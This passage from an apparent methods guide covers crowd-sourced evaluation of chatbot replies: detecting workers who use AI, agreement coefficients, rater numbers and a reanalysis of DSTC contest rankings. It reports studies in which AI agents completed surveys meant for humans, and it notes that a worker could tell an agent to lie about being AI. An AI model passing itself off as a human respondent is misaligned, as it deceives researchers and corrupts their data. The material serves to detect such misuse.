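A worker can paste the hotel's entry and the reply into a chatbot and copy its score. The score may be sensible, and the worker will probably pass the hidden checks, but the researchers will report a machine's judgement as a person's. If that chatbot uses the same model as the one under test, the model is rating its own replies.

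The best evidence on how often crowd workers use AI to complete tasks comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 tasks the workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers used ChatGPT for 1 percent of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Although 68 percent of the workers used it for a submission at least once, 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

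The true rate could be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for machine-written text does not cover. Researchers almost always paid for assisted work, including all 60 submissions where the instructions were known to forbid AI.

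AI use appears to be far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones on both platforms. They flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific and 84 percent of 49 on MTurk for repeatedly pasting in text from elsewhere or admitting to using AI. The flags don't prove AI use, but the gap is too large to ignore. All participants had approval rates above 98 percent, so a high approval rate is a poor filter. Ji and colleagues recruited on MTurk before ChatGPT existed, so a repeat of their study there today may not get the same pass rates.

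Xu and Malkin also tested which checks still work. The table gives their results and what they imply for a rating task.

| Check | Result | Value for a rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension question | 67% of suspected AI users answered correctly, against 91% of the others | Useful, because many people who use AI for writing still click carelessly |
| Recording copying and pasting | The clearest sign of AI use in written answers | Weaker, because a worker can type in a score without pasting anything |
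| Open question ("What's the shape of a red ball?") | 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle" | A clue, but not enough to exclude anyone |
| Asking whether the worker used AI | 39% said yes on MTurk, nobody on Prolific | Cheap, but misses many users |
| Asking workers not to use AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to 0%, which could be chance | Cheap and makes the rule clear |
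| Minimum completion time | Suspected AI users took longer (a median of 10 minutes, against 6) | Catches careless clicking, not AI use |
| Blocking copy and paste | 29% of responses on MTurk were of very low quality, such as "yes" to an open question | Not worth using |

Many researchers still rely on completion time to spot machine-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, and 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign.

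Ratings have no writing style that could reveal whether a worker copied them from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check instead whether they contain information that a model could not have supplied. The researcher has a model rate the replies, then groups those that it rated the same, for example all the replies it gave a 4. Within this group, the method measures how often a worker's rating matches another worker's rating of the same reply, and subtracts how often it matches the other worker's rating of a different reply. Careful workers notice which of these replies deserve a 3 or a 5, so their ratings might match 70 percent of the time for the same reply and 50 percent of the time for different replies, a result of 0.2. A worker who copied the model gave every reply in the group a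 4, so their ratings match others' equally often in both comparisons and the result is about zero.

In simulations with two sets of subjective labels, the method was the most robust of those that Zhang and colleagues compared. It works against people who copy or click at random, but can miss subtler cheating, such as forming an opinion and then adjusting it towards the model's. It also works only if careful workers agree on something that the model misses. That may not happen when they rate the accuracy of a simple fact, such as a parking price, because a good model and a careful person will nearly always give it the same score.

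### Automated respondents

An AI agent can complete a survey without a person reading it. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood built one in 2025 whose answers looked human and evaded detection. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the available counts support them. In a 2026 comparison cited by Sehgal and colleagues, agents made up no more than 1 percent of respondents on most platforms. In two large surveys described in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Prolific's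 own check flagged nobody in the United States and two people in Britain.

Asking for human answers can stop some AI agents from completing a survey. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026. Gemini refused to complete any version of the survey. When the survey asked for human answers, Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity still finished 7 of 30. When Claude and Perplexity did complete a survey, they disclosed that they were AI in 61 of 63 cases. However, a dishonest worker could tell an agent to lie.

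Visual tests are harder for AI agents to pass. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, against 17 percent of agent runs. Such tests can be quick. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 Prolific participants found a number hidden in a moving image, in about 11 seconds on average. Agents are improving quickly, so a researcher should try current ones on the test before relying on it.

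The Association for Psychological Science reports an investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little or no English. The investigation also found MTurk worker accounts for sale on Facebook. People with so little English may pass a visual test but can't judge whether a reply fits an English conversation, so the task should also include a short reading question.

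## Measuring agreement and choosing how many raters

Even workers who read every hotel entry carefully will disagree about some replies. A researcher needs to know how much they disagree to decide how many people should rate each reply. Several coefficients measure agreement, and they can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

### Agreement beyond luck

In this invented example, two raters have scored ten replies for accuracy.

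| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same score, here 60 percent. With three or more raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would agree on about 20 percent of the replies. Two who gave nearly everything a 5 would agree on nearly everything, even if they hadn't read the replies.

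Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. P is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

To find E, the researcher multiplies the two raters' shares for each score and adds the products. Rater A gave 40 percent of the replies a 5 and rater B gave 20 percent a 5, so both would choose 5 by chance 8 percent of the time. Over all five scores, E is 20 percent, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

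Kappa treats a 5 against a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 5 against a 1. This is too harsh here, because the raters never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa takes the size of each gap into account, often by squaring it:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap observed) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

The observed figure is 0.4, because the scores differed by one point on four of the ten replies. The chance figure is 4.16, so weighted kappa is 0.90. Some researchers use the plain gap instead of its square, which gives a different result, so researchers should state which they used.

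Both kinds of kappa assume that the same two people rated everything. On a crowd platform, each reply may have a different set of three workers, and some ratings may be missing. Krippendorff's alpha copes with both:

alpha = 1 − (mean squared gap between ratings of the same item) / (mean squared gap between any two ratings in the whole set)

For the ten replies, alpha is 0.91. With unordered labels such as "supported" and "unsupported", the gap is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. An ordinal version uses the order of the scores without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

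The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance of the ratings, which measures how spread out they are, into parts with different causes:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(items) comes from real differences between the replies, V(raters) from differences in the raters' severity, and V(error) from everything else. The ICC in the example is 0.91. Rater B is a little stricter, with a mean of 3.2 against 3.6. Some versions of the ICC leave V(raters) out of the formula, which raises the result to 0.94. This makes sense if the same people rate every reply and the researcher only wants to rank the replies. If a hotel requires a chatbot to average at least 4, differences in severity are a source of error and V(raters) should stay in the formula.

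Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

E = (sum of q × (1 − q) over all labels) / (number of labels − 1)

Here q is the share of the two raters' combined ratings that have a given label. For the ten replies, AC1 is 0.50, the same as kappa. The two coefficients differ sharply only when one label is much more common than the others.

Which coefficient to report depends mainly on who rated what:

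| Ratings | What to report |
|---|---|
| Two raters, same items, labels without an order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, same items, ordered scores | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, or different raters for different items | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores that the researcher will average | ICC for a single rating and for the mean |
| Nearly all items with the same label | Kappa or alpha, with AC1 beside it, and the number of items on which raters agreed about the rare label |

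For a typical crowd evaluation with scores from 1 to 5, this means reporting alpha and the ICC.

### When nearly every response is good

Agreement between raters is harder to measure when the chatbot is good. The table shows three invented studies in which two raters judged whether a document supported each of 100 responses. In each study they disagreed on six responses, and each rater marked three of those six "unsupported".

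| Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 91 | 3 | 6 | 94% | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both raters chose "supported" for 94 responses, and each chose it 97 times in total. Under kappa, chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.18 percent, slightly above the observed 94 percent, so kappa is negative. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8 percent, so nearly all the observed agreement counts as agreement beyond chance.

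The low kappa reflects a real problem, so it isn't a good reason to report AC1 instead. Each rater found three faulty responses, but they had none in common, so a developer who wanted to fix the faults would get two completely different lists. AC1 is high because a second rater would usually choose the same label, but that is of little use to the developer. AC1 even falls slightly, from 0.94 to 0.93, when the raters agree on three faults instead of none.

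Kappa has a different weakness here, because it depends on very few responses. If one rater had also noticed one of the three faults the other found, kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.26. Publishing the counts themselves is therefore best. In the three studies, at least one rater called 6, 9 and 53 responses unsupported, and both raters did so for 0, 3 and 47 of them.

The same problem appeared in the Danish National Encyclopedia's deployed question-answering system. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had three people rate 100 of its answers on scales from 1 to 5.

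| Quality | Mean score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the retrieved sources | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Relevance of the retrieved sources | 4.21 | 0.60 |

Hussain and Nielbo are probably right to blame the ceiling effect for the alpha of 0.01, but wrong to add that even perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha near 0 if almost every answer had the same score. If all three raters had given a 3 to the same two answers and a 5 to the rest, they would have agreed on every answer, and alpha would have been 1. (If every rating had been a 5, alpha would have been undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.) An alpha near 0 means the lower scores hardly ever fell on the same answers.

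A ceiling effect lowers alpha because raters have few real differences to detect but make as many mistakes as before. The mean of 4.78 still suggests that most of the answers were faithful, but the individual ratings are poor evidence of which ones were less faithful.

A researcher who needs to find the bad answers can add harder questions to the sample or pick more responses that are likely to be wrong. But the planted false replies that check workers' attention should not count towards alpha, because they are easy to spot and would raise it without showing that workers can tell the real replies apart.

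### Percentages that look better than they are

Some studies count two scores as agreeing if they are within one point of each other. Suppose two raters ignore the replies and pick scores at random, each giving 10 percent threes, 40 percent fours and 50 percent fives. They differ by more than a point only when one picks a 3 and the other a 5, which happens 2 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10 percent of the time. They therefore agree within one point on 90 percent of the replies. If they used all five scores equally often, they would still agree on 52 percent.

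Amani and colleagues used this measure to check three people's ratings of 30 chatbot responses for factuality, relevance and completeness. The raters agreed within one point between 83 and 87 percent of the time. The percentages alone don't show whether this reflects careful rating or mostly high scores.

In a separate check on 30 examples, three people judged whether cited sources supported the claims in a response, and agreed 78.2 percent of the time. If that figure is an average over pairs of raters, kappa depends on how often they chose "supported". If they chose it half the time, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.56. If they chose it 85 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 74.5 percent and kappa only 0.15.

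Majority votes can mislead in the same way. Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, had three workers answer each question about film-recommending chatbots and collected more answers when there was a tie. The first three answers produced a majority for 92 percent of the questions. But on a three-point scale, three people answering at random would produce a majority 78 percent of the time.

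### How much agreement to expect

Joko also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is more informative. The dataset, CRSArena-Eval, contains 20,962 ratings from 109 workers, covering 467 conversations with nine chatbots. Joko compares it with AB-ReDial, an earlier set of ratings of ReDial conversations.

| Quality | CRSArena-Eval | AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a response | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Interestingness of a response | 0.38 | 0.21 |
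| Understanding of the user | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Task completion | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Efficiency | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Arousing the user's interest | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Overall impression | 0.57 | 0.32 |

In both datasets, workers agreed more on whether a response was relevant than on whether it was interesting. This is a good sign for appropriateness ratings, which depend partly on relevance.

The higher figures for CRSArena-Eval may reflect better ratings, as Joko concludes, but the nine chatbots also differed widely in quality, which alone would raise alpha. For example, if differences in raters' severity and their mistakes together produce a variance of 0.5, and the quality of the conversations also has a variance of 0.5, the reliability of a single rating is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. If the conversations are more alike, with a variance of 0.2, reliability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, even though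 the raters are just as careful.

Fixed thresholds for agreement should be treated with caution because the scores depend on how much the chatbots differ as well as on how good the raters are. Under one common guideline, an ICC below 0.50 is poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate and above 0.75 is good. Under another, Krippendorff's alpha must be above 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. A study of four similar chatbots may miss these thresholds even if its raters are excellent, and a study with mediocre raters may pass them because it includes one terrible chatbot.

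Thresholds for one agreement coefficient don't apply to another. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) had three Prolific workers judge 491 questions about recovery from opioid addiction, most of them machine-written. They chose AC1 because they expected most questions to pass each test. AC1 ranged from 0.63 for whether a question sounded human to 0.99 for whether it fitted a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner.

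An AC1 of 0.99 shows that workers nearly always gave the same answer, but not that they could recognise the exceptions. The role was also often easy to identify, because some of the methods Kaur and colleagues compared tended to produce questions that stated it outright ("I am a patient"). The 0.99 is therefore not comparable with Joko's 0.61 for relevance.

Trained annotators checking responses against a document can reach considerably higher agreement than most of the figures in Joko's table. Rashkin and colleagues' full-time annotators, for example, reached 0.76 when judging whether a source supported conversational answers.

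### How much averaging helps

A short formula gives the reliability of a mean from that of a single rating. Suppose that the ratings have a total variance of 1 and a single rating has a reliability of r. Real differences between replies then account for a variance of r, and severity and slips for the remaining 1 − r. The mean of k ratings keeps the real differences in full, but it divides the variance from severity and slips by k, as long as the raters err independently. The reliability of the mean is therefore

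r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.30, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.30) / (1 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.56. Reliability is 0.68 with five raters, 0.79 with nine and 0.81 with ten, so reaching 0.80 takes ten raters. In the study of answers about diabetic kidney disease, reliability rose from 0.647 for one rater to 0.902 for the average of five, which matches the formula.

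*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* reports crowd workers' ratings of film conversations, collected on Prolific. After their checks, Müller and colleagues had 1,053 sets of ratings of 200 conversations. In each set, a worker answered 18 questions about a conversation on a five-point scale. Each conversation had four to eight raters, with an average of about five. The table lists some of the 18 qualities rated, and its last column applies the averaging formula to the single-rater figures.

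| Quality | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.59 | 15 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 23 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 30 |

Accuracy and satisfaction had the highest reliability, and humanness had the lowest. Even with about five raters, none of the 18 qualities reached a reliability of 0.75, and three stayed below 0.50.

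The workers had no reference document and took the position of the person asking for a film, so by "accuracy" they presumably judged how well the suggestions suited that person. Checking a parking price against a hotel's entry leaves less room for opinion, so single ratings should be more reliable. The conversations were also between two people, so they may have differed less in quality than replies from several chatbots would. A hotel that tests chatbots may therefore need fewer than ten raters per reply, but it should check this with its own pilot.

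Averaging only removes errors that differ from rater to rater. If every worker believes a false price that the chatbot states confidently, the mean of 30 ratings will be just as wrong as a single one. The same applies to the strong halo effect that Müller and colleagues found, since averaging does not remove an overall impression that all the raters share.

The formula applies to means, but *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) describes two methods that don't depend on it. A researcher can repeat the whole study with new raters and compare the two sets of combined scores. The paper reports two such repeats for a well-known set of ratings of how similar pairs of words are. If each item already has many ratings, the researcher can instead simulate repeats by drawing new samples from them. Both methods should also work for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

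Hussain and Nielbo's results look odd under this formula. If single faithfulness ratings had a reliability of 0.01, the mean of three would have a reliability of about 0.03, and its correlation with any other measure should not be much above 0.17, the square root of 0.03. Yet the mean had a rank correlation of 0.59 with an LLM judge's scores. A few extreme disagreements may have lowered alpha, which can weight large gaps heavily, without much effect on the rank correlation. The human ratings may therefore contain more information than one would expect from their alpha.

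### Zeros that severity cannot explain

The figures above come from a statistical model that estimates severity separately. Müller and colleagues blame severity for the zeros that a simpler model gave for 17 of the 18 qualities, including accuracy. This explanation sounds natural, but it doesn't fit the paper's own formulas:

simpler model: V(items) / (V(items) + V(leftover))

fuller model: V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

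The simpler model has no separate term for differences in rater severity, so they count toward the leftover variance. The fuller model gives them their own term, V(raters), which is still in the denominator. Müller and colleagues gave each worker a random selection of conversations, so V(leftover) should be about the same as V(raters) + V(error), and both formulas should give about the same answer. For example, if V(items) is 0.30, V(raters) is 0.20 and V(error) is 0.50, both give 0.30. Both formulas include rater variance, and leaving it out would raise the result to 0.38.

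Bad luck is also an implausible explanation. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a reliability as low as 0.06, so a true value of 0.30 should not have come out as zero.

Krippendorff's alpha gives another reason to doubt the zeros. For accuracy it was 0.28, close to the fuller model's 0.30. Alpha falls when some raters are more severe than others, although Müller and colleagues treat it as a measure of whether raters put the conversations in the same order, regardless of severity. If one rater gives three replies a 3, a 4 and a 5, and another gives them a 1, a 2 and a 3, the order is the same but alpha is about zero. Differences in severity large enough to reduce the simpler estimate to zero should therefore have reduced alpha to almost zero as well.

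Transparency was the only quality without a zero, and both models gave it 0.22, as the formulas predict. The most likely cause of the 17 zeros is a fault in the calculation, such as a coding mistake or software that failed to find the best fit, but the paper lacks the detail to confirm this. Whatever the cause, the zeros are not evidence that severity makes crowd ratings unreliable. The fuller model's figures agree with alpha and are the ones to use for planning.

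### Choosing the number of raters

The averaging formula can be rearranged to give the number of raters that a study needs. For a target reliability of R,

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

With r = 0.30 and R = 0.80, k is 9.3, so each reply needs ten raters. Because r has to be estimated from a pilot, the pilot's size matters. If three people rate 30 replies and the estimate of r is 0.30, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.06 to 0.54 for the true value. The study might then need anywhere from 4 to 63 raters per reply. With five raters and 200 replies, the range narrows to between 0.23 and 0.37, or 7 to 14 raters. A small pilot is therefore too imprecise for deciding how many raters to hire, though it can expose unclear instructions.

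High reliability is expensive. At $15 an hour and one minute per rating, three ratings for each of 200 replies cost $150 in wages, ten ratings each cost $500, and 30 each cost $1,500. Humanness would need 30 ratings per reply, given the reliability Müller and colleagues found. If a quality needs that many raters, it is probably better to define it more clearly or replace it with a more specific question.

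The right number of raters also depends on how the scores will be used. Finding out which replies are wrong, or testing an automatic method against the scores, requires a reliable score for every reply. Müller and colleagues rightly advise against relying on one person's ratings for this.

When researchers compare chatbots by their average scores, however, rating errors also cancel out across replies. The table shows three ways to distribute 600 ratings of one chatbot, assuming that a single rating has a reliability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of one point, and that many different workers share the task.

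| Replies | Ratings per reply | Typical error in the chatbot's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0.079 points |
| 200 | 3 | 0.052 points |
| 600 | 1 | 0.041 points |

Rating 600 different replies once each makes the score of any single reply unreliable, but it gives the most precise average. A sample of 60 replies may happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions, and extra raters can't correct for that. The advantage disappears if the researcher has only 60 suitable questions, or if writing a reference document for each takes longer than rating the reply.

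Researchers can't calculate agreement with only one rating per reply. A sensible compromise is to collect one or two ratings for most replies and at least five for a random subset of 100 or more. Researchers can then use the subset to measure reliability and spend the rest of the budget on covering more questions. They should also publish the individual ratings with an anonymous number for each worker, so that readers can calculate other agreement coefficients and check for harsh raters.

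## Combining the two scores and ranking systems

Once raters have scored every response, the researcher has to combine hundreds of ratings into an overall score for each chatbot. The DSTC organisers averaged the accuracy and appropriateness ratings, lowered the result for questions that a system had failed to recognise, and ranked the systems by the final score. The averaging and the penalty can each change the ranking, and many of the gaps between teams were small enough to be due to chance.

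### The results of the three contests

The systems date from 2021 to 2023 and are long out of date, so their scores matter now only for what they reveal about rating. In DSTC9, 24 teams submitted 105 entries. The organisers chose 12 finalists with automatic measures, and crowd workers rated those. Kim and colleagues published these scores, with numbers in place of the teams' names:

| Rank | Team | Accuracy | Appropriateness | Average |
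|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Human reference | 4.5930 | 4.4513 | 4.5221 |
| 1 | 19 | 4.3917 | 4.3922 | 4.3920 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.3480 | 4.3634 | 4.3557 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.3544 | 4.3201 | 4.3373 |
| 4 | 15 | 4.3793 | 4.2755 | 4.3274 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.3360 | 4.3076 | 4.3218 |
| 6 | 7 | 4.3308 | 4.2989 | 4.3149 |
| 7 | 18 | 4.3309 | 4.2859 | 4.3084 |
| 8 | 13 | 4.3763 | 4.2360 | 4.3061 |
| 9 | 23 | 4.3082 | 4.2665 | 4.2874 |
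| 10 | 11 | 4.2722 | 4.2619 | 4.2670 |
| 11 | 20 | 4.2283 | 4.2486 | 4.2384 |
| 12 | 21 | 4.1060 | 4.1560 | 4.1310 |
| – | GPT-2 baseline | 3.7155 | 3.9386 | 3.8271 |

Team 19 had the highest score on both ratings. Only 0.07 points separated second place from ninth. The baseline, a simple system that the organisers supplied for comparison, was far behind. It did much worse on questions about San Francisco, which the training data didn't cover, than on questions about Cambridge. The top two teams did slightly better on San Francisco. A test with only Cambridge questions would therefore have made the baseline look closer to the finalists than it was.

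For DSTC10, 16 teams submitted 59 entries, and eight reached the final. The organisers ran two baselines, the GPT-2 system from the year before and Knover, an early model from the team that had won DSTC9. Kim and colleagues report the following scores:

| Rank | Team | Accuracy | Appropriateness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Human reference | 3.5769 | 3.4814 | 3.5292 |
| 1 | B10 | 3.4947 | 3.3523 | 3.4235 |
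| 2 | B04 | 3.3356 | 3.3021 | 3.3189 |
| 3 | B08 | 3.3433 | 3.2559 | 3.2996 |
| 4 | B14 | 3.2935 | 3.2815 | 3.2875 |
| 5 | B02 | 3.2932 | 3.2271 | 3.2602 |
| 6 | B12 | 3.2546 | 3.2336 | 3.2441 |
| 7 | B16 | 3.1874 | 3.1251 | 3.1563 |
| 8 | B07 | 3.1315 | 3.1007 | 3.1161 |
| – | GPT-2 baseline | 2.7425 | 2.7894 | 2.7659 |
| – | Knover baseline | 2.7793 | 2.7435 | 2.7614 |

In DSTC11, 14 teams submitted 48 entries, and Kim and colleagues had workers rate seven of them:

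| Rank | Team | Accuracy | Appropriateness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Human reference | 2.9189 | 3.6422 | 3.2806 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.9095 | 3.6596 | 3.2846 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.9005 | 3.6535 | 3.2770 |
| 3 | 13 | 2.9100 | 3.6321 | 3.2710 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8908 | 3.6487 | 3.2697 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.9046 | 3.6348 | 3.2697 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.8856 | 3.6518 | 3.2687 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.8912 | 3.6427 | 3.2670 |
| – | Baseline | 2.8715 | 3.6348 | 3.2531 |

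(The report's text names Team 3 as the most accurate, but Team 3 was not a finalist, and the scores point to Team 13.)

The baseline's accuracy score was 0.88 points below that of the human reference responses in DSTC9, 0.83 below in DSTC10 (for GPT-2) and only 0.05 below in DSTC11. The DSTC11 winner had a slightly higher average than the human reference responses, 3.285 against 3.281.

### Why the people's own answers scored so low

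The contest's results may not mean that chatbots had caught up with people at summarising reviews by 2023. Zhao and colleagues studied the same task, with the same definition of accuracy and human responses from the same test set, and got a very different result. Their workers gave the human responses 4.50 for sentiment accuracy, while the contest's workers gave 2.92. The language model T5 scored 3.87 in their study, which is 0.63 points below the human responses, even though it was given the correct reviews. The contest baseline also used T5 but had to find the reviews itself, so it should have been even further behind.

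The quality of the human responses can hardly explain the difference, since both studies drew them from one collection. Better chatbots can't explain it either. They would narrow the gap, but they wouldn't lower the score of a person's answer. Several other causes are possible:

- Many of the contest's workers may have rated carelessly. Zhao and colleagues used workers who had passed a qualification test, and the contest report doesn't describe how the organisers chose theirs. Random clicking gives a mean of 3, close to the accuracy scores of every system. But to shrink a gap of 0.63 to 0.05, more than nine in ten scores would have to be unrelated to the response.
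- Workers may have misread the scale. They labelled each review as positive or negative before they scored the responses, and some may have gone on to score how favourable the response was. That would also put every system near the middle.
- Contrast may have raised the scores in the smaller study. Its workers saw good answers beside some poor ones, including review sentences picked at random. This could account for part of the difference, though 1.6 points seems a lot.

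The individual ratings could show whether workers were careless or had misread the scale, but the published means can't. Careless workers would agree no better than chance, while workers who had misread the scale would give low scores wherever the response was unfavourable.

The earlier fall, from 4.59 in DSTC9 to 3.58 in DSTC10, is just as hard to explain. The wording of the question stayed the same, but the conversations were now spoken, and the speech recogniser got about a quarter of the travellers' words wrong. If the workers read that text, they may have struggled to follow it. The human answers were also less tidy, and the workers may have been stricter. Researchers should include human reference responses in every round and compare chatbots with those, never with the previous year's scores. Even this comparison is unreliable if the raters can't tell good responses from bad, as may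 have happened in DSTC11.

### What equal weights do

Averaging the two ratings gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of appropriateness. If the DSTC9 organisers had ranked the finalists on accuracy alone, Team 3 would have fallen from second to fifth, and Team 13 would have risen from eighth to third, although only one finalist scored lower than Team 13 on appropriateness.

Small changes in the weights matter less. Team 3 keeps second place until accuracy counts for about 74 percent of the total, when Team 15 overtakes it. Team 19 wins with any weights because it led on both ratings. Anyone who publishes a ranking can do this calculation in a minute, and readers can then see whether the order depends on weights they might not have chosen.

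Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If every system scored 4.3 for appropriateness, that rating would have no effect on the order, whatever its weight. In DSTC10, the finalists' accuracy scores were spread over 0.36 points and their appropriateness scores over 0.25, so accuracy had more influence on the ranking.

Raters who combine several qualities into one score may give some much more weight than others. *Overview of the Tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Yoshino, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for grammar, relevance, fluency and informativeness from a DSTC10 contest on chat with internet memes, along with an overall score that annotators based on all four. On the easier test set, Team 3 had the highest average over the four qualities, at 3.64 against 3.63 for Team 1, but the annotators gave Team 1 the higher overall score, 3.74 against 3.69. They apparently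 gave more weight to grammar and relevance, where Team 1 was ahead, than to informativeness, where it trailed by 0.20.

An average can also mix a checked result with an unchecked one. *Overview of the Ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, by Gunasekara, Kim and colleagues, describes a contest in which workers planned a trip with a chatbot and said whether the chatbot had succeeded. The workers couldn't see the database, so the organisers checked whether the chatbot's details matched it. One team's chatbot succeeded in 82.6 percent of conversations according to the workers, the highest rate in the contest, but in only 62.0 percent after the check. The ranking used the mean of the two rates, and the top two teams tied at 74.8. On the checked rate alone, one of them would have won by 70.2 to 68.8. It is hard to see why the unchecked rate should have counted at all, since being satisfied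 at the time doesn't help a traveller who has a booking at the wrong hotel.

For a hotel chatbot, a minimum standard makes more sense than an average. The researcher could require a mean accuracy of, for example, 4.5, and use appropriateness only to choose among the chatbots that reach it. The researcher could also count the responses that score at least 4 on both ratings, which requires both scores for each response, not just the two means. If 90 percent of a chatbot's responses pass on accuracy and 90 percent pass on appropriateness, the share that pass on both could be anywhere from 80 to 90 percent.

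The researcher should fix the rule before seeing the scores, for the same reason that the rules for excluding workers should be fixed in advance. The two ratings also leave out things a buyer would care about, such as speed. According to *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*, the DSTC9 winner's method for deciding whether a question needed a document would take about 46 minutes per turn on a single graphics card.

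Weights also affected which systems the workers rated. To choose the DSTC9 finalists, the organisers ranked every entry on each automatic measure and averaged the reciprocals of its ranks. An entry that comes first on half the measures and tenth on the rest scores 0.55, which beats the 0.50 for an entry that comes second on all of them. Eight of the measures compared a response's wording with the human reference response, and only six covered recognising the question and finding the document. A team that found the right documents but phrased its answers unusually could therefore miss the final. DSTC11 also averaged reciprocal ranks. Its Team 4 was better at finding the relevant reviews than four of the seven finalists, but no worker rated its answers.

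### The third score inside the average

The official DSTC9 scores contain a third ingredient besides the two ratings, a system's success at recognising which turns called for a document.

Two quantities describe that success. Precision is the share of the turns flagged by the system that really needed a document, and recall is the share of the turns needing a document that the system flagged. The F-measure combines them:

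F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The organisers took the ratings of the correctly flagged turns and added them up. They divided the sum once by the number of turns that the system had flagged and once by the number that needed a document, then combined the two results in the same way as precision and recall. If m is the mean rating on the correctly flagged turns, the first division gives m × precision and the second gives m × recall. The official score is therefore

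2 × (m × precision) × (m × recall) / (m × precision + m × recall) = m × F

The official score is the mean rating on correctly detected turns times the detection F-measure. Suppose 100 turns need a document, and a hotel chatbot flags 95 turns, 90 of them correctly. Its F-measure is 0.923. If its answers on those 90 turns average 4.5, its official score is 4.5 × 0.923, or about 4.15.

Anyone can therefore divide out the detection score. The table shows the result for the average of the two ratings. These figures are calculated from the published tables, and the organisers did not report them.

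| New order | Team | Official rank | Detection F | Mean rating on detected turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 7 | 0.9635 | 4.472 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.9726 | 4.459 |
| 3 | 23 | 9 | 0.9618 | 4.458 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.9702 | 4.447 |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0.9886 | 4.443 |
| 6 | 15 | 4 | 0.9803 | 4.414 |
| 7 | 11 | 10 | 0.9675 | 4.410 |
| 8 | 21 | 12 | 0.9396 | 4.397 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.9911 | 4.395 |
| 10 | 17 | 5 | 0.9839 | 4.393 |
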